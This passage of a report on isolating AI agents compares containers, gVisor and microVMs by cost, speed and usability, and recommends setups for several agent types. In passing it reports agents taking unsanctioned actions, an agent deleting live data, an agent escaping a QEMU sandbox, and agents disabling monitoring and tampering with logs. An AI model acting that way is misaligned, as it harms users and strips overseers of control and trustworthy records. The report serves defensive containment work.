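| The agent's own restraint | 19 unsanctioned actions in the AI Security Institute's runs | Not applicable, because internet access was on | No |
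| Network filter that approved a whole address | Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files | The virtual machine | No |
| Database permissions | Replit's agent deleted live data, July 2025 | No control stopped the deletion | No |

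## What stronger isolation costs, and which agents justify it

A second kernel would have helped in only a few of the incidents of 2026. It could still be a sensible default for every agent if its drawbacks were so small that operators had no reason to leave it out. Those drawbacks include startup delay, memory use, slower work inside the sandbox, lost features and maintenance.

### Starting a sandbox

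The best-known figures for microVMs date from 2018, when Amazon launched Firecracker and said a microVM could start in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic still repeats both numbers in its deployment guide. The memory figure covers only the virtual machine monitor, so the guest's kernel and programs need additional memory. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds. A conventional virtual machine with a full operating system usually takes at least several seconds to start, and reinstalling a separate computer takes minutes.

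A startup delay of a few hundred milliseconds hardly matters in a twenty-minute session, but it can matter when an agent starts a new sandbox for every command. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that setting up a container or microVM can be disproportionate for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. If an agent ran 1,000 such scripts, they would take 50 seconds altogether. Starting a new microVM for each script, at 125 milliseconds each, would add about two minutes, while using one microVM for the whole session would add only 125 milliseconds. Sandlock aims to start in under 10 milliseconds by restricting an ordinary Linux process, so the script still runs on the host's kernel.

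According to *Readie* (2026), existing sandboxes start slowly because they have to load libraries, packages and datasets, often from remote storage. Readie starts each sandbox from a saved copy of memory that already contains the packages a script is likely to need. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this shortened start-up time and total time. Readie's sandboxes are containers, so the loading delay is not specific to microVMs. An operator who switches from microVMs to containers for a faster start may find that most of the delay remains.

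Google avoids the wait with warm pools of running sandboxes. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, say that Google's managed Kubernetes service, GKE, can allocate 300 sandboxes a second per cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 milliseconds. Both work for Google, and they don't give the cluster size or test method. These figures are plausible, but they measure how fast GKE hands over sandboxes that are already running, not how fast it can start new ones. At 300 requests a second, a burst would empty a pool of 3,000 in ten seconds if nothing refilled it. Later requests would wait for a cold start, which Royal and Hockin say takes seconds.

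### Agents per machine

Plain containers need little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which studied models working in Docker containers, each container used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak. Two 2026 tests measured how many agents or browsers fit on one machine under stronger isolation. *Do more with less* (Williams and Linde, 2026) reports Google's test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In the other test, the Kubernetes project's Agent Sandbox developers ran a web browser in each sandbox and let the machine move idle memory to a fast disk (swap).

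| Design | OpenClaw agents (Google) | Browser sandboxes (Agent Sandbox) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Not tested | 200 |
| gVisor | 88 | 160 |
| Kata microVM | 61 | 50 with Cloud Hypervisor, 20 with QEMU |

Based on the browser figures, a company would need a quarter more machines for gVisor than for plain containers. It would need four times as many as for plain containers with Kata on Cloud Hypervisor, and ten times as many with Kata on QEMU, a virtual machine monitor with more devices. Google's test suggests a much smaller gap between microVMs and gVisor, with microVMs needing only 44% more machines.

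The workloads probably explain part of the gap. Browsers leave a lot of memory idle, which may be harder for a host to reclaim from a guest that manages its own memory. The Agent Sandbox developers also name the machine only for the plain containers, so the Kata runs may have used a different one. Even with the 200 plain containers, the slowest 1% of browsers took about four and a half minutes or longer to become ready.

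Google advertises a cost reduction of up to 75% per agent, but most of that comes from suspending idle agents and restoring them when work arrives, rather than from replacing microVMs with gVisor. Williams and Linde got 274 agents onto the machine this way, but compared that with microVMs that ran all the time. A company could suspend idle microVMs too, so it is fairer to compare the two without suspension, when the machine held 61 agents in microVMs and 88 in gVisor. When Google kept a warm pool ready for sudden demand, the same machine held 133 agents, about half as many as with the cheapest settings.

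### How much slower the work gets

Anthropic publishes rough figures for how much gVisor slows programs down. Pure computation runs at about normal speed because it makes few system calls, and simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower.

These slowdowns affect only the time an agent spends running code. If running code takes up a fraction *f* of the session, and isolation makes it *s* times slower, the whole session takes 1 + *f*(*s* − 1) times as long. In the study of models working in Docker containers, running code took about 2% of the session time, and the models took most of the rest. If gVisor doubled the time spent running code, the session would take 2% longer. A tenfold slowdown would add 18%, and a 200-fold slowdown would make the session almost five times as long.

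gVisor should therefore slow most agents very little, but it could make some software builds impractical. For the healthcare agents described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence took 20% to 40% longer, but the agents rarely had to wait for a file. Coding agents may slow down more, because compilers and test tools open many files. *Sandlock* adds that build tools can depend on fine details of Linux's system calls that gVisor doesn't reproduce exactly. A microVM has an ordinary Linux kernel, so it is a good alternative for those builds.

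*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a more elaborate design, which puts the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the program that enforces its permissions in another. The agent could take over its own virtual machine, and even the host, without gaining control of the permissions or the log. The team, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, ran 12 tasks six times each and compared Airlock with a single confidential virtual machine that held everything.

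Local work took 33% longer with Airlock, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. The whole task took only 7% longer, because calls to the model accounted for more than 70% of the time. Keeping a tamper-evident record added another 4%. The baseline was a virtual machine, so these figures don't measure the overhead of moving from a container to a virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues used a development board to approximate hardware that isn't yet available, and they expect the real hardware to be faster.

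### Graphics processors and upkeep

Most agents call a model over the network and don't need a GPU themselves. Agents that train or test models do need one, which can limit how the operator can isolate them.

| Design | Access to a graphics processor | Main work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain container | Through the host's driver | Hardening the settings and patching the host's kernel |
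| gVisor | Through gVisor, which exposes part of the host's driver | Installing the runtime and checking that programs work |
| MicroVM | None in Firecracker; a whole card in Kata with a suitable monitor | Maintaining guest kernels and finding machines that support virtualization |
| Conventional virtual machine | A whole card | Removing unneeded devices, then confining and patching the monitor |
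| Separate computer | Direct | Buying it, wiping it and moving files in and out |

A GPU assigned to one virtual machine is unavailable to the others, even while its agent waits for a model to respond. Suspending the agent could free the GPU. Techzine's *Google introduces Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes* reports that GKE's snapshots of running pods also support workloads that use GPUs.

The upkeep depends heavily on the cloud provider. Podala Narasimha finds that Google offers gVisor as a managed part of its Kubernetes service and Microsoft offers Kata. In late 2026, Amazon had no managed equivalent in its Kubernetes service, so customers had to install and patch the runtime themselves. The Kubernetes project's guide to trying Kata requires a machine with nested virtualization, the feature that the Januscape attack depended on.

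Anthropic compares isolation methods by strength, speed and effort. The comparison includes its own sandbox runtime, which uses features of the host's operating system to restrict an ordinary process.

| Option | Strength of isolation | Slowdown | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | Good, with secure defaults | Very low | Low |
| Docker container | Depends on the setup | Low | Medium |
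| gVisor | Excellent if set up correctly | Medium to high | Medium |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker or QEMU) | Excellent if set up correctly | High | Medium to high |

The sandbox runtime's "good" rating comes from its defaults, since it shares the host's kernel as a container does. By default, its proxy also accepts the destination a program names without inspecting the encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach addresses that aren't on the allowlist.

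The last row is too broad to help someone choose a virtual machine. It gives Firecracker and QEMU the same rating, although Dinaburg's agent escaped from QEMU but not Firecracker. A "high" slowdown also fits poorly with the Firecracker start-up figures in the same guide. The ratings are useful for deciding what to consider first, but they are Anthropic's judgements, not test results.

### Features that stop working

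For a developer running one agent on a laptop, the extra memory that isolation needs may matter less than whether everyday tasks still work. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 ran their agents in any kind of isolation, 35 never had, and seven had tried it and stopped. Six of those seven stopped because the security benefit didn't seem worth the effort.

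Of the 33 people with sandbox experience, eight complained about having to set everything up again, eight about network ports, and seven about sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow. The sample is small. A third of the 68 respondents worked in security, so Prasakis thinks sandboxes are even less common among developers in general.

In October 2026 Prasakis published tests of 23 everyday capabilities in microVM products for Macs. A product passed a test if it had a built-in way to do the task, however awkward. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, which Prasakis developed, each passed 19. Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each passed 12. The table shows the main failures.

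| What the developer wants | Products that failed |
|---|---|
| A program in the sandbox notices when a file changes on the Mac | All five |
| Paste an image into the agent's session or copy text out of it | All except SideKernel |
| Use the agent's existing login | All except SideKernel |
| See which internet addresses the agent looked up | All except Docker Sandboxes |
| Store passwords and keys for other services securely | All except Docker Sandboxes |
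| Make a new network port available without a restart | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM |
| Save newly installed software from a running sandbox | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM |
| Block all internet addresses except chosen ones | SideKernel |

Many of these failures have an easy workaround that weakens the isolation. A developer who can't easily bring one file into the sandbox may share her whole home folder. If the sandbox has no secure place for a key, she may paste it into a file the agent can read. If a port doesn't work, she can avoid the problem by running the agent directly on the Mac. Prasakis didn't measure how often people do these things, but his survey suggests that inconvenience can make them give up on a sandbox.

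SideKernel gives up some protection for convenience. It automatically shares the current folder with the agent and makes every port the agent opens available on the Mac. Prasakis acknowledges that a hijacked agent could destroy the folder's contents or use a port to offer the developer a malicious service.

The scores measure features, not how hard each product is to escape. Prasakis graded his own product, and nobody has formally reviewed its security. He also seems to have scored one test too generously. As written, it requires that a developer be able to bring in an outside file without typing a command on the Mac, yet three products passed by using such a command. On a strict reading, Docker Sandboxes would have 18 passes, and Microsandbox and SmolVM would have 11 each.

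### What each protection saves

An operator also needs to estimate how much loss the isolation would prevent. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose attackers or errors subvert ten of a company's agent sessions a year. In each of these sessions, the agent has a 5% chance of escaping if it runs in a container, or 0.5% if it runs in a microVM. An escape costs the company the $2 million at risk on the host. The agent also has a 50% chance of causing a $200,000 loss with the credentials it was given.

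The expected yearly loss is the number of subverted sessions multiplied by the average loss in each. For a plain container, that is 10 × (0.05 × $2,000,000 + 0.5 × $200,000), or $2.0 million.

| Protection | Loss from escapes | Loss through credentials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| MicroVM | $0.1 million | $1.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Container, with credentials cut to a tenth | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |
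| MicroVM, with credentials cut to a tenth | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |

"Cut to a tenth" means that the credentials can now do only $20,000 of damage. Either protection alone saves $900,000, and using both saves $1.8 million. The two protections save the same amount because of the numbers chosen, and changing one assumption would often make their savings differ.

| Changed assumption | Saved by a microVM | Saved by cutting credentials | Better first step |
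|---|---|---|---|
| The host holds only $200,000 of value | $90,000 | $900,000 | Credentials |
| Good patching lowers the escape chances to 1% and 0.1% | $180,000 | $900,000 | Credentials |
| The credentials could do only $20,000 of damage to begin with | $900,000 | $90,000 | MicroVM |
| A badly configured container raises its escape chance to 50% | $9.9 million | $900,000 | MicroVM, or a repaired configuration |
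| A very skilled agent has escape chances of 50% and 40% | $2.0 million | $900,000 | Moving valuable data off the host |

In the last case, the microVM saves more than narrower credentials would, but the company still expects to lose $9 million a year. Taking the other workloads off the host would help far more than either measure.

The number of subverted sessions changes both savings by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is larger, but it does affect whether either protection is worth buying. Suppose the company spends $50,000 a year on machines for plain containers. On the Agent Sandbox browser figures, Kata with Cloud Hypervisor would add $150,000, well below the $900,000 it would save. If only one session a year were subverted, it would save $90,000, less than its added cost. gVisor would add $12,500 and, in that same case, save $80,000 even if it lowered the escape chance only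 to 1%.

Average losses also don't show whether a single escape could put the company out of business. With ten subverted sessions a year, the chance of at least one escape is about 40% for the container and 5% for the microVM. A small company might reasonably pay for the microVM just to reduce that risk.

The formula treats the two kinds of loss as separate, but they overlap if an escape would also expose the keys of a credential broker on the same host. Moving the broker to another machine reduces what an escape could expose and may cost less than stronger isolation for every agent.

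### An agent that only reads and summarises

Either a hardened container or a tool like Anthropic's sandbox runtime is enough for a law firm's agent that summarises contracts, if the agent doesn't run code or hold credentials that let it change anything.

The operator should give the agent read-only access to the documents for the current job and let it contact only its model. The operator should also promptly patch the program that opens the documents, because a malicious file could attack it directly. The agent could still be tricked into writing a misleading summary, and Podala Narasimha notes that this is a matter for the people who review the agent's work.

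The agent needs a second kernel once it can run code. If it can send messages, it needs tighter network limits and approval, and if its memory is shared between clients, it needs a separate store for each one. A more skilled model alone is a weaker reason to change the isolation, since the agent still has no tool for running an attack.

### A company's coding agent

The billing agent runs packages that nobody has reviewed, so it should have a second kernel whenever its host holds anything else of value. On Kubernetes, gVisor is the easiest place to start, and the team should move to Kata if its usual builds fail or become too slow under gVisor. On a laptop, a microVM product that supports the developer's daily tasks is better than one with slightly stronger isolation that she soon switches off.

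A hardened container is still a reasonable choice if the company gives each session its own rented virtual machine and deletes the machine afterwards, as CircleCI does for some customers' jobs.

In either case, the agent needs a token limited to one branch, a fresh workspace for each task and a package proxy that can contact only approved indexes. If the company later lets the agent deploy its own code or read customer data, it should add human approval and a separate identity for that work. If the agent becomes able to find new flaws in virtual machines, the company should use a smaller virtual machine monitor, install fixes faster and remove other workloads from the host.

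### A public service that runs strangers' requests

A service that runs code for anyone should expect deliberate attacks from its first day. An attacker may be able to keep trying with new accounts. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of escape (an invented figure), 1,000 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one escape. The operator therefore has to limit and detect repeated attempts as well as make each one difficult.

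Ordinary containers on Kubernetes are not enough for this. Kubernetes can still manage the service if every session runs in its own microVM with a small virtual machine monitor. gVisor is a defensible, cheaper choice when the host holds little of value. The operator should delete each sandbox after use instead of returning it to the warm pool. *Readie* warns that sharing live memory between requests can also weaken isolation.

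The service also needs to require a login, limit outgoing connections and keep company credentials out of the sandboxes. The Modal case showed that isolating customers from one another doesn't prevent one of them from using the service to attack outsiders. If customers begin to store valuable data there, or common models become able to escape from microVMs reliably, each customer should have a separate machine. When somebody publishes an escape that has no fix yet, the operator should stop running different customers on the same affected machine until a fix or a reliable workaround is in place.

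### An agent that operates a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes already has most of the controls this agent needs, but operators have to add limits on how the agent uses its authority. Podala Narasimha's scheme lets the agent read and propose changes automatically in all environments. The agent may make direct changes automatically in development, but must notify people in staging and get approval in production. Deletions require approval in development and staging, and the control plane blocks them in production.

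Podala Narasimha also limits the changes each agent can make. If an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same object, or a change doesn't ease the problem that triggered it, the system stops the agent and calls a person. He considers repeated, ineffective repairs the most likely harm because they don't require an attacker. An agent that keeps restarting a service whose database has failed can make an outage worse, and no form of isolation would prevent that.

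Any scripts the agent writes should run in a sandbox without cluster credentials, and a second kernel is useful there. The agent, its gateway and its tool servers also need to run on separate nodes from other powerful workloads. When an agent acts for an employee, it should have no more authority than that employee.

The team should review the whole arrangement before letting the agent make changes in production without approval, or giving it access to secrets, roles or a second cluster. If a new model can attack the gateway, the team should move the gateway off any node the agent could take over and test whether the admission rules still apply when the gateway fails.

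### A hacking evaluation with safeguards off

No standard platform is enough by itself for an agent that is being tested on breaking into systems with its usual safeguards off. The operator should use separate computers on a network with no outside connection, copy in the necessary packages beforehand and run each attempt in its own microVM. Attempts should not share a package proxy, a login or any other service that can store messages. These measures make each test expensive, but a laboratory runs far fewer of these tests than ordinary coding sessions.

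Before the model starts, somebody should check that the network is closed, and a person with authority to stop the run needs to watch it live. The logs should be stored where the agent can't change them, since Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits found agents disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. Airlock is a promising way to protect the logs, but it is still a development-board prototype, so operators can't rely on it yet.

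Before evaluating each more capable model, the operator should test the environment again, including by having that model try to escape from a copy that holds nothing valuable. If the evaluation needs a website or another online service, the operator should build an offline copy of it. An operator who can't meet these conditions should leave the safeguards on or not run the evaluation.
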